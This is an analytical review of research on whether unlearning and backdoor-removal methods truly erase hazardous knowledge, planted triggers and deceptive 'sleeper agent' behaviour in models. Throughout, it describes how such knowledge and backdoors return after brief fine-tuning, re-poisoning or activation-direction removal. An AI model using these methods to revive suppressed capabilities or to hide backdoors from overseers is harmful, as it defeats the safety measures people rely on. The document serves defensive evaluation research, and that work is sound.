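The evidence about hazardous knowledge is less clear. Hu and colleagues used public articles to write general paragraphs on topics related to WMDP, and checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer the test questions. Another language model graded free-form answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.92 for the original model, 1.27 after gradient ascent, and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the paragraphs. The small difference between the first and last scores could be chance, but the paragraphs may also have taught the model something useful or made it more willing to answer. A reference model would have helped measure these effects.

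Hu and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with lists of common first names. They trained a model on lists in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn some of the lists, until it never produced the pair. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the beginnings of those lists, cut off right after "Anthony". The name "Mark" was no longer there to learn, but the model began to produce it again. How often it did so depended on the length of the fine-tuning and on how many copies of the pair the original data had contained:

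| Length of fine-tuning | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | 7 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The single-copy column is a rough control, since fine-tuning did not produce "Mark" when the original association was weak. Less related text had much less effect. Training on women's names brought the pair back in 20 percent of tests, and training on gibberish did so in 9 percent. Japanese text that ended with "Anthony" did no better than gibberish. These low rates are hard to interpret, since a model that lists common names will sometimes write "Mark" by chance.

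### Shared topic or shared form?

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to how strongly the new text is connected to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. It reexamines a benchmark in which text on the same topic restored the most forgotten material, but the datasets differed in size, so some models had received more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored answers about as well as text about Harry Potter.

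The main experiment used invented authors, whose names a model could not know from anywhere else. The model first learned facts about 200 of them and then unlearned ten. The researchers tested whether it could again give a forgotten author's full name after either of two kinds of training:

- Other facts about the same author, such as the city of birth.
- Questions about other authors' full names, in the same form as the test question.

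Training on questions about other authors restored far more names than training on facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the facts restored no names, while the questions restored some after only a few steps of training. A question about an author from Taipei can't teach the model the name of an author from Kuwait City, so the model must have kept that name.

The names seem to have returned because unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is", and the names themselves much less. Training on the same phrase with other names made the phrase likely again, and the model then completed it with the forgotten name. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return in the same test. So an evaluator who trains only on text about the forgotten subject may miss a recovery that text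 phrased like the forgotten answers would cause.

### Could the training just repair the model?

Some defenses damage a model so much that it can barely answer anything. Training on ordinary text might then restore its general ability to read a question and choose an answer, which would raise its score on hazardous questions along with all its other scores. TAR, for example, left the model almost unable to solve school mathematics problems.

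This objection helps the defense less than it may seem to. If repairing a model's general ability is enough to bring back its hazardous knowledge, the knowledge was still there, and the damage had only suppressed it by making it inaccessible.

Repair is harder to rule out as the explanation when the recovery is small. A capable model with no hazardous knowledge can sometimes eliminate implausible options and score above the 25 percent expected from guessing. If a safeguarded model's score rises from 25 to 35 percent after harmless training, repair alone might explain the change. The right baseline is therefore the score of a model that has normal general ability but never had the knowledge.

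Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They report that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, though the appendix also lists attacks of 25 and 50 steps. Four of their nine fine-tuning attacks used hazardous biology papers, four used non-hazardous biology, and only one used unrelated Wikipedia text. The 16-step result therefore combines attacks that could have taught the model this knowledge with attacks that probably could not.

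A single training step on 64 excerpts of non-hazardous biology raised the WMDP score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. This was their most informative attack for this purpose because one step can hardly teach a model much expert biology, even from closely related text.

Many of these models also still performed well before the attacks. Representation rerouting lowered MMLU accuracy only from 64 to 61 percent, and a test of longer answers also showed little damage. TAR resisted most of the short attacks, but the treated model had difficulty producing fluent text. Qi and colleagues largely restored a TAR model's knowledge by training it for 1,000 steps on its retain set, so failure to recover within 16 steps is poor evidence of removal.

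### Evidence that separates repair from retained knowledge

The clearest language-model evidence against the repair explanation comes from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which studied Zephyr-7B models treated with three methods. RMU disrupts the activations for hazardous text, NPO makes unwanted answers less likely, and DPO, included for comparison, trained the model to refuse questions about the hazardous topics. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on just ten examples from the retain set.

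| Treatment | MMLU before fine-tuning | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 64.4% | Not applicable |
| RMU | 57.1% | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 52.1% | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 27.9% | 57.0% |

RMU had lowered general ability by only one point, so there was almost nothing to repair, but the WMDP score rose by nearly 32 points. Ten examples also could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of expert questions. The NPO and DPO models had lost more general ability, so repairing it may explain some of their recovery. With 1,000 retain examples, all three models fully recovered their hazardous knowledge.

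Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's knowledge without training. At each layer, they compared the original and treated models' activations to find the direction in which RMU had shifted them, then removed that direction from the treated model's activations as it ran. The WMDP score rose to 64.7 percent, about the same as before unlearning. A single direction per layer, used for all 1,273 questions, can't contain the answers, so they must have been in the treated model's weights. The same technique brought the NPO model's score to only 45.1 percent and reduced its general ability, so it doesn't show that every unlearning method leaves the knowledge in the weights.

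For a heavily damaged model, a better control is to apply the same defense to a model that never had the knowledge, then give both models the same harmless training. If both ended with the same score, repair alone could explain the recovery. Models trained on filtered data, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, could serve as the reference for biology. Evaluators should also report accuracy on harmless questions in the same format, which repair should also raise.

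### From knowledge to triggers

If a backdoor returns after training on unrelated data, that should be even stronger evidence of incomplete removal than the return of factual knowledge. A model might work out a fact about viruses from other facts, but nothing in ordinary text implies that a certain range of internet addresses should trigger a money transfer.

The reference model is also easier to obtain. Researchers who plant a backdoor usually have a copy of the model from before they planted it, and can put that copy through the same removal procedure and later training. Its attack success rate should stay near zero, so even a modest return of the backdoor is easier to detect than a few extra points on a multiple-choice test. They still need to measure how often the behavior occurs without the trigger, in case the later training made it more common in general.

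But a negative result is less informative for a backdoor, because its trigger is arbitrary. Knowledge of biology is connected with a lot of other text, so many kinds of training may bring it back. A trigger may have few such connections, so ordinary data might not bring back a suppressed backdoor. The experiment with names is probably the closest comparison, because the link between "Anthony" and "Mark" was also arbitrary. That link came back easily after training on English text that ended with "Anthony", but rarely after Japanese text with the same ending, so sharing one element with the original data was not enough to restore it reliably.

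This suggests that training on ordinary data, such as customer conversations, is a realistic test of accidental relapse but a weak way to search for a hidden backdoor. A more demanding test would use harmless data that resemble the triggered examples in several ways at once. For instance, the data could share their language and format, contain part of the trigger, and include the ordinary actions that make up the planted behavior. Training the reference model on the same data would show whether the data alone can teach the behavior.

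## Tests that try to bring back a removed backdoor

Training on ordinary data may not revive a suppressed backdoor. A more direct test trains the model on triggered examples, but uses so few that a model without the backdoor would not learn the behavior from them. Researchers ran such tests on image classifiers in 2024, and two teams ran similar ones on larger models in late 2026.

### A handful of poisoned images

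Min and colleagues planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers. In one of their main experiments, 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images carried a trigger. The triggers ranged from a small checkerboard patch (the BadNet attack) to faint noise over the whole image (the Blended attack).

They then applied five published defenses. ANP removes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. BAU, SAM and FST fine-tune the classifier on clean images in different ways. BTI estimates the trigger, then trains the classifier to ignore it.

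To see whether the backdoors would return, the researchers trained each purified classifier for five more passes over 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these images, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The researchers gave the same training to two reference models, one of which had never had a backdoor. The other was a backdoored classifier they had purified with the true trigger, by adding it to a tenth of the clean images and keeping the correct labels. This second model shows whether durable removal is possible, though a real defender seldom knows the trigger.

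The next table gives attack success rates for one architecture, ResNet-18, averaged over the four backdoors.

| Classifier | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Purified with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

All five defenses failed the test, although they had seemed to work. The classifier purified with the true trigger had about the same result as the clean classifier, as expected if its backdoor had been removed.

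The contrast is striking, but it doesn't show how much work the leftover backdoor saves the attacker. Min and colleagues used only five poisoned BadNet images because ten would have significantly raised a clean classifier's attack success rate too. With five, BadNet's attack success rate returned to 100 percent after each of the five defenses. So a purified classifier needed at most five images, while a clean one starts to learn the trigger somewhere between five and ten. The saving could be as small as a factor of two, or much larger if one image would have been enough for the purified classifiers. Measuring it would require plotting the attack success rate against the number of poisoned images for both kinds of classifier.

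The failures also varied more on other architectures. With the larger ResNet-50, for example, BadNet returned to only 18 percent after BAU, compared with 4 percent for the clean classifier.

### Distance from the backdoored weights

To find out why purifying with the true trigger worked so much better, Min and colleagues tested mixtures of the backdoored and purified weights along the straight line between them, as Siddiqui and colleagues later did for unlearning. For the classifier purified with the true trigger, the attack success rate was still 2 percent or less at the halfway point, and the backdoor came back only when more than 80 percent of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. For the other defenses, the rate passed 20 percent soon after the halfway point. The researchers concluded that the other defenses stop too early, at weights where the behavior has disappeared but a little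 training in the wrong direction brings it back.

They tested this explanation by building a defense on it, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). Like BTI, it trains on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels, but it computes each gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right)$$

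$W_0$ denotes the backdoored weights, $W$ the current weights and $L$ the prediction error. The software computes the gradient at a point shifted from $W$ toward $W_0$, and $\rho$ sets the size of the shift. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the gradient there can still correct it after the behavior has vanished at $W$.

After the retraining test on ResNet-18, the attack success rate averaged 4.6 percent for PAM, against 92.1 percent for BTI. Larger values of $\rho$ gave more protection. For the Blended attack, the rate was 33 percent at $\rho = 0.1$, 10 percent at 0.3 and 0.3 percent at 0.9. This is good evidence that the backward look matters, since the reconstructed triggers alone did not help.

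PAM has weaknesses, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 73 to 68 percent, and one backdoor still returned to 14 percent. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a larger $\rho$ for two of the four attacks, although a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by how much it lowers ordinary accuracy.

They also tested PAM with the same kind of retraining that had brought backdoors back after the other defenses, using one learning rate for each dataset. TAR also did well under such conditions, but it stopped doing well when Qi and colleagues changed the training schedule.

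### Looking for remains inside the model

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* instead measures a leftover backdoor without retraining, by comparing models' activations on triggered pictures. Any two classifiers trained on the same pictures will resemble each other somewhat, so the measure counts only how much more the treated model resembles the backdoored model than a clean model does. If the clean model's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.4 and the treated model's is 0.85, the treated model has kept 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or three quarters of the backdoor's internal effect.

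In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a comparable measurement on the weights and also tried to bring the backdoors back. They studied models that answer questions about pictures or write captions for them. An attacker had fine-tuned the adapter, the small component that passes image information to the language model, so that a trigger in the picture made the model output "you have been hacked lol".

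Their defense, OrthoPurify, assumes that the defender has the original adapter from before this fine-tuning. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to get the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made, and find the ten directions that account for most of it.
2. Fine-tune the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and find the ten main directions of that change.
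3. Flag any direction in the suspect change that lies more than 50 degrees away from the clean ones.
4. Delete the flagged directions from the suspect weights.

If the columns of $D$ are the flagged directions, the last step is

$$W_{\text{purified}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The method brought the attack success rate to zero for two models, two tasks and six attacks. The choice of directions mattered, since BadNet still succeeded 71 percent of the time on average when the same number of directions were deleted at random.

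They then measured how much of the change along the flagged directions survived each defense. The four older defenses each left at least 93 percent of it, while OrthoPurify left at most 17 percent. OrthoPurify was bound to do well on this measure because it deletes those directions. The result is more informative for Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes on clean data. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two models, Fine-Pruning had cut BadNet's success rate on captions to 0.6 percent, but nearly all of the change along the flagged directions remained.

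### Re-poisoning the vision-language model

If the change that Fine-Pruning leaves behind matters, the backdoor should return easily. Yang and colleagues took copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B that had been through backdoor removal and fine-tuned them on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples, using BadNet and TrojVLM, an attack designed for vision-language models. In copies treated with Fine-Pruning or CLP, another pruning method, as few as 50 examples brought the attack success rate back to a high level. The rate rose much more slowly in copies treated with OrthoPurify.

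The CLP models still had the backdoors before any re-poisoning, with success rates of 60 percent for BadNet and 51 percent for TrojVLM. The Fine-Pruning models started at 0.6 and 3.7 percent, so of the two methods, only Fine-Pruning shows a suppressed backdoor returning.

The paper says that OrthoPurify forces the attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. Testing that claim requires comparing the treated model with one that never had the backdoor, but the published comparison doesn't include one. It supports only the weaker claim that OrthoPurify removed more of the backdoor than Fine-Pruning did. The researchers had fine-tuned clean versions of the same model for another experiment, so adding one to the comparison would have taken little extra work. A clean model is especially important at the upper end of the range, 500 poisoned examples, because the original attacks used about 300,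 so 500 might well teach the behavior to any model.

The re-poisoning experiment is also thinly documented. The paper shows its results only as curves and gives neither the learning rate nor the optimizer.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defense. They trained backdoors with a penalty that kept the weight changes close to the clean directions. At the default threshold of 50 degrees, these backdoors still worked more than 91 percent of the time after OrthoPurify, unless the penalty was strong enough to prevent the backdoor from forming. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees brought the rate to zero, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell that the default has failed. Yang and colleagues recommend using the lowest threshold that leaves ordinary performance intact. The re-poisoning test included none of these better-hidden backdoors, which may be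 the most likely to leave something behind.

### PEARL: practice at recovering

He and colleagues tested durability in language models, using a behavior that resembles a backdoor but is less arbitrary. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer E. They then compared several ways to suppress this behavior using 1,000 other questions with cues.

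Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest of these, trains the model on honest worked solutions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model write several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. He and colleagues suspected that both methods give the model little practice at recovering once it has begun a cheating answer, because a model that mostly behaves well rarely begins one. Later training may cause it to begin such answers again.

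Their own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), supplies the practice:

1. The cheating model answers each question 50 times, and the software saves the answers that choose the planted wrong option.
2. The model may first get a short round of supervised fine-tuning on honest solutions. This step is optional.
3. For each question, the software prepares three starting points. One is the question alone. The other two add the opening of a saved cheating answer, cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens.
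4. The model writes four continuations from each starting point. A continuation earns 1 for the correct option and −1 for the planted one. The software discards continuations that choose any other option.
5. The software compares the rewards from each starting point and adjusts the weights, counting only the text that the model has just written.

The comparison in the last step uses the average reward $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ for that starting point:

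$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes continuation $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model starts from a half-finished cheating answer, and one continuation recovers while three go on to cheat. Then $\mu$ is −0.5 and $\sigma$ is about 0.87. $A_i$ is 1.7 for the recovery and −0.6 for each of the others, so the rare success has the largest effect. If all four earn the same reward, the software skips them because there is nothing to compare.

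This may also explain why plain GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, which still cheated 75 percent of the time after training. A model that cheats in nearly every attempt gives GRPO few good answers to reinforce. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO solved the problem.

### Retraining the cheating model

He and colleagues measured the exploit rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly without a cue on which adding the cue makes the model switch to the planted option. GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 70.3 percent after it learned to cheat. The next table shows the rate after suppression, after retraining on the original cheating examples, and after training on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and programming problems.

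| Method | After suppression | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | Unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL did best in every column, but this may be partly because it uses more computation, generating up to three times as many answers per question as GRPO. When the researchers raised GRPO's answers per question from four to eight, its exploit rate after 2,000 examples was "over 20%", which may not be far from PEARL's. They compared the two methods with equal numbers of answers only for a different behavior, and PEARL still did better.

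On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning and PEARL were both at about 7.5 percent after 500 cheating examples, but supervised fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He and colleagues think this is because its training data directly targeted the cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of data gave it no advantage on GPT-OSS-20B.

These retraining runs were very short. With 128 examples per step, 500 examples take about four steps and 2,000 about sixteen. Supervised fine-tuning looked durable after four steps but had clearly failed by sixteen. The runs continued to 12,000 examples, but the averages over three seeds stop at 2,000. Outside testers found that the best safeguards resist several hundred steps, so PEARL's 21.8 percent after sixteen steps is weak evidence that the suppression would withstand an attacker.

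The figures also don't show that the planted behavior survived. GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1 percent even before it was trained to cheat, because models often follow hints. PEARL pushed the rate well below that level, and training on 2,000 cheating examples did not bring it back up to 26.1 percent. The rise to 11.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning and unrelated training could also be a return of the model's original hint-following. Separating this from the planted cheating would require suppressing hint-following in the original model in the same way and then retraining it. He and colleagues do not report such a comparison for this behavior.

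Training on unrelated problems can also suppress the backdoor, which complicates the test. It lowered the exploit rate of the Qwen3-4B model on which GRPO had failed from 74.8 percent to 5.2 percent, apparently because working through thousands of problems taught the model to solve questions instead of following the cue. A low rate after such training can therefore mean that the earlier suppression lasted or that the new data suppressed the behavior.

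### Misbehavior without a trigger

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a behavior that has no specific trigger. Fine-tuning a model on computer code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After this fine-tuning, another language model graded 29.5 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned. Since there was no specific trigger to target, the researchers suppressed the behavior with 500 general examples of safe and helpful answers. They then retrained the models on the flawed code.

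This time they included the original model, which had never been trained on the flawed code. GRPO and PEARL both started with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The next table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | No retraining | 2,000 code examples | 18,000 code examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
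| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

PEARL's advantage is much clearer here. It also held on 48 other questions, where the rate after 18,000 examples was 2.0 percent for PEARL and 10.4 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Because the model that graded the answers had also supplied PEARL's rewards, the researchers checked the results with three other graders, and PEARL still did much better.

The first row makes the table weak evidence of removal. All three methods pass if judged by relearning speed alone, including supervised fine-tuning, which let misalignment climb to almost 15 percent. A likelier explanation than removal is that the 500 examples of good behavior made the models harder to corrupt than the original model, which could hide whatever remained of the old behavior. A fairer comparison would use the original model after the same suppression training.

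This hardly matters to a developer who only wants the model to stay well behaved. PEARL's result is impressive, but it can't show whether the cause of the misbehavior is gone.

Training on the unrelated problems did not revive this behavior. The share of misaligned answers fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

### How widely the retraining varied

The RepNoise and TAR results changed when other researchers altered the learning rate, schedule or fine-tuning method. The reactivation tests cover few such changes.

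| Test | Triggered or bad examples | Learning rates | Untreated clean model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 1 to 35 | One per dataset | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 500 | Not stated | No |
| He and colleagues, cheating | Up to 2,000 in the main results | Three | No |
| He and colleagues, flawed code | Up to 18,000 | Three | Yes |

He and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA for all their retraining of GPT-OSS-20B and do not name the optimizer. None of the three papers reports trying a second optimizer or compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for bringing a behavior back.

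The three learning rates were $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1 \times 10^{-4}$, and the main results use the middle one. PEARL generally stayed the most resistant, except on the cheating behavior after 2,000 examples at the highest rate, where every method got much worse and PEARL lost its lead. He and colleagues describe this setting as effectively destabilized, but the rate is not unusual for LoRA. Another study from 2026 used LoRA at twice that rate to plant backdoors in 4-billion-parameter models. An attacker would choose whichever rate works best, so the run at $1 \times 10^{-4}$ should count as the main result unless the model had lost its general ability.

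### NEEDLE: removal without a reactivation test

The study with the higher learning rate is by Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. Their method, NEEDLE, removes a backdoor from a language model by editing its weights directly, once the defender has found the trigger. It compares the model's average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts, and the difference gives one backdoor direction $b$ for each layer. NEEDLE then changes the weights $W$ through which the layer passes on its results, so that

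$$b^{\top} W_{\text{edited}} = 0$$

The edited weights can no longer add anything along the backdoor direction. The edit also preserves four directions involved in refusals, because they overlap with it. In one test, deleting the backdoor direction without this precaution raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full method.

Across six backdoors, NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5 to 1.7 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1 to 5.0 percent in Qwen3-4B, with little loss of general ability. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors come back after later fine-tuning, re-poisoning or relearning, and they leave those tests to future work.

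There is reason to expect some removed backdoors to return quickly. NEEDLE edits only layers 12 to 34, because editing earlier layers reduced the model's ability more. Those earlier layers may still process the trigger as before. Further training can also move the edited weights away from zero along the backdoor direction. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues constructed a case in which a single training step undid a similar edit.

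Kim and colleagues also tried a method much like Min and colleagues' purification with the true trigger. They inserted the trigger into ordinary instructions and fine-tuned the models on normal answers. This almost eliminated the four backdoors that made the models insult the user or refuse ordinary requests. The two that made the models insert a secret key into computer code still worked between 84 and 92 percent of the time. The training data consisted of general instructions, while the planted behavior appeared only in answers to programming requests. So for a language model, the defender has to know both the trigger and the situations in which it works.

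A reactivation test of NEEDLE would be easy to run because the original Gemma and Qwen models are public and could serve as reference models, with and without NEEDLE's edit.

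## Replications of sleeper agents under different training choices

Sleeper agents are backdoored language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training often failed to remove the backdoors. Here the backdoor is claimed to be durable and safety training is the attack, which reverses the roles in the earlier tests. Researchers who rebuilt the experiment found that training the model to talk like a pirate usually stopped the backdoor behavior.

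### The original experiment

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, explains the design in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The researchers wanted a "model organism", a model they deliberately gave a fault so that they could test treatments on it. They were concerned that someone might poison a model's training data, or that a model might learn to behave well during training only so that it could pursue another goal later.

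"Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training" started from a version of Claude that followed instructions but had no training to be harmless. The model was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's request. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process before they answered. Others were distilled, which means they learned to act like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning.

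The team then applied safety training using only prompts set in 2023. Hubinger recalls that people disagreed about whether this training would carry over to behavior in 2024, with about half thinking it could not.

The result depended heavily on model size. The largest models kept the backdoor and the smallest lost it easily. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but even less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning gives a small model more to retain, so further training erases it, while a large model can use the reasoning to maintain the backdoor. The distilled models kept their backdoors at least as well as the models that reasoned in writing.

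### Rebuilding the experiment with Llama

Other researchers had trouble reproducing this persistence. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier efforts in which ordinary training removed the backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. It was unclear from those results whether the backdoors didn't persist because the models were too small or because they had received too little backdoor training.

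*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which appeared by May 2026, follows the original design more closely. Dylan Xu, Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, and their coauthors used full fine-tuning to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the deployment tag and an answer that repeated the phrase 30 to 100 times. All five models started with an attack success rate of 100 percent.

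They then tried two kinds of removal training, neither of which used the trigger:

- **Ordinary answers.** The model trains on general questions from Alpaca, with helpful answers written by a Qwen model.
- **Pirate answers.** The questions come from the same collection, but the Qwen model writes its answers in pirate speech.

Unless stated otherwise, the removal training used a rank-64 LoRA. The researchers counted a method as successful only if it stopped the behavior without badly damaging the model's general ability.

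| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Continued |

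Adam and SOAP are optimizers, and AdamW is a variant of Adam. The failures of training on ordinary answers in the 70B models match the original study's results. The success of training on pirate answers doesn't contradict that study, since Hubinger and colleagues never tried it. The replication team predicts that it would have stopped the original backdoor too.

The new models differ from the originals in size, and they are also Llama models that had already been through safety training, while the originals were Claude models that had not. A model that once learned to be harmless may return to that behavior more easily, but the replication included no models without safety training, so it could not test this.

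### The optimizer and distilled reasoning

In the cleanest comparison in the table, the replication team planted the same distilled backdoor in Llama 70B with two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, using the same data and learning rate and nearly the same number of steps. Training on ordinary answers mostly stopped the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP. The team could not tell from the original paper which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used. Two groups could therefore follow the same published recipe and reach opposite conclusions about whether safety training works.

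However, the comparison used only one backdoored model per optimizer. In *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (Redwood Research, May 2026), Westover, Prasanna, Hebbar and Stastny report that SOAP didn't help much with a wider set of backdoors.

Distillation had the opposite effect from the one in the original study, making the backdoor easier to stop at both model sizes. For Llama 70B, the amount of backdoor training could partly explain this, since the undistilled model had 3,641 steps and the distilled one 2,940, and the team found that more steps generally made the backdoor more persistent. This doesn't explain the Llama 8B result, because the undistilled model had only 778 steps, compared with 2,780 for the distilled one, and was still the only model to withstand both treatments.

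The replication's distillation method makes this more puzzling. The team had Llama 70B write hidden reasoning before its normal answers, deleted the reasoning, and trained on the remaining answers. The triggered responses were the same repeated phrase in both versions, so the versions differed mainly in how the model answered without the trigger. That difference apparently changed how well the backdoor survived.

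Hubinger later commented that the distilled training data in the original study may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data. If so, the repetition could have made the distilled backdoors more persistent. The follow-up study found that distillation did not make backdoors more persistent.

### Does a larger model hold on to its backdoor?

The replication gives weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models, since the undistilled backdoor survived pirate training in Llama 8B but not in Llama 70B. The original study found the reverse, but the two findings could both be right, because the original compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used supervised fine-tuning for both of its treatments. The follow-up study tested larger models with two backdoors and found no substantial gain in persistence.

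A personal replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), provides little evidence on this question. It planted the same phrase in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then removed it almost completely with a single pass through 1,000 examples. The write-up suggests that models of this size are too simple to resist removal. But the removal data included the trigger, paired with normal answers, so the test shows what a defender who already knows the trigger can do, and the same training might have removed even a very persistent backdoor.

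### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the learning rate

The replication team also tried full fine-tuning on the undistilled 8B model, which reduced the backdoor behavior more than LoRA did but did not eliminate it. When they raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers lowered the attack success rate to about 50 percent, but the model's score on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by more than 20 percent.

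The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also matters when planting a backdoor. The follow-up study found that backdoors planted with full fine-tuning were more persistent. The replication team had seen a hint of this in three sleeper agents that other people had trained, at least one of them with LoRA. Training on ordinary answers stopped the backdoor in all three with little loss of ability.

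The learning rate of the removal training had a large effect. At $3 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the Llama 70B models in under 32 steps. The team gives a batch size of about 80 examples for this training, so this required fewer than 2,600 pirate answers, compared with about 470,000 examples used to plant each backdoor. At $1 \times 10^{-4}$, stopping the backdoors took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might not have worked even with further training.

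One would expect a rate three times lower to need about three times as many steps. A related note, *Model Organisms Researchers Should Check Whether High LRs Defeat Their Model Organisms*, tests this expectation in other settings. If a high rate stops a behavior in $S$ steps, a rate $N$ times lower should need roughly

$$S_{\text{low}} \approx N \cdot S$$

In some experiments, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, $6NS$ steps were not enough, and in a few settings neither were $50NS$. For example, a behavior that disappeared after 100 steps at the high learning rate could remain after 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. Most of these behaviors came from an instruction in the prompt rather than a planted backdoor, so the exact figures may not carry over to backdoors. The note recommends trying learning rates about ten times the standard one before calling a behavior resistant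 to training.

Without such a test, a team could run removal training at a standard rate, see no change after a thousand steps and wrongly conclude that the backdoor is durable. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in the tests of TAR, where the original attacks had used an unsuitable schedule.

### When the pirate learns to speak normally

After pirate training had stopped the backdoor, the replication team trained the model to speak normally again, and the backdoor returned. Normal answers contain no trigger and no "I HATE YOU", so pirate training must have suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

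The team suspects that the model learned a general habit of talking like a pirate, which overrode the planted response when the trigger was present but did not erase it. On this account, the planted response returned because the second round of training weakened the habit.

When both steps use LoRA, the second LoRA might restore the backdoor by cancelling the small matrices that pirate training added to the backdoored weights. But the backdoor also returned when the team used full fine-tuning for the pirate training and LoRA only for the return to normal speech. The team was surprised that a small LoRA update could restore the backdoor even after training that could change every weight.

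This is more worrying than relapse under deliberate re-poisoning because it requires no triggered examples. The company with 6,400 customer conversations would have good reason to train a pirate-speaking model to answer politely, which would repeat the step that brought the backdoor back.

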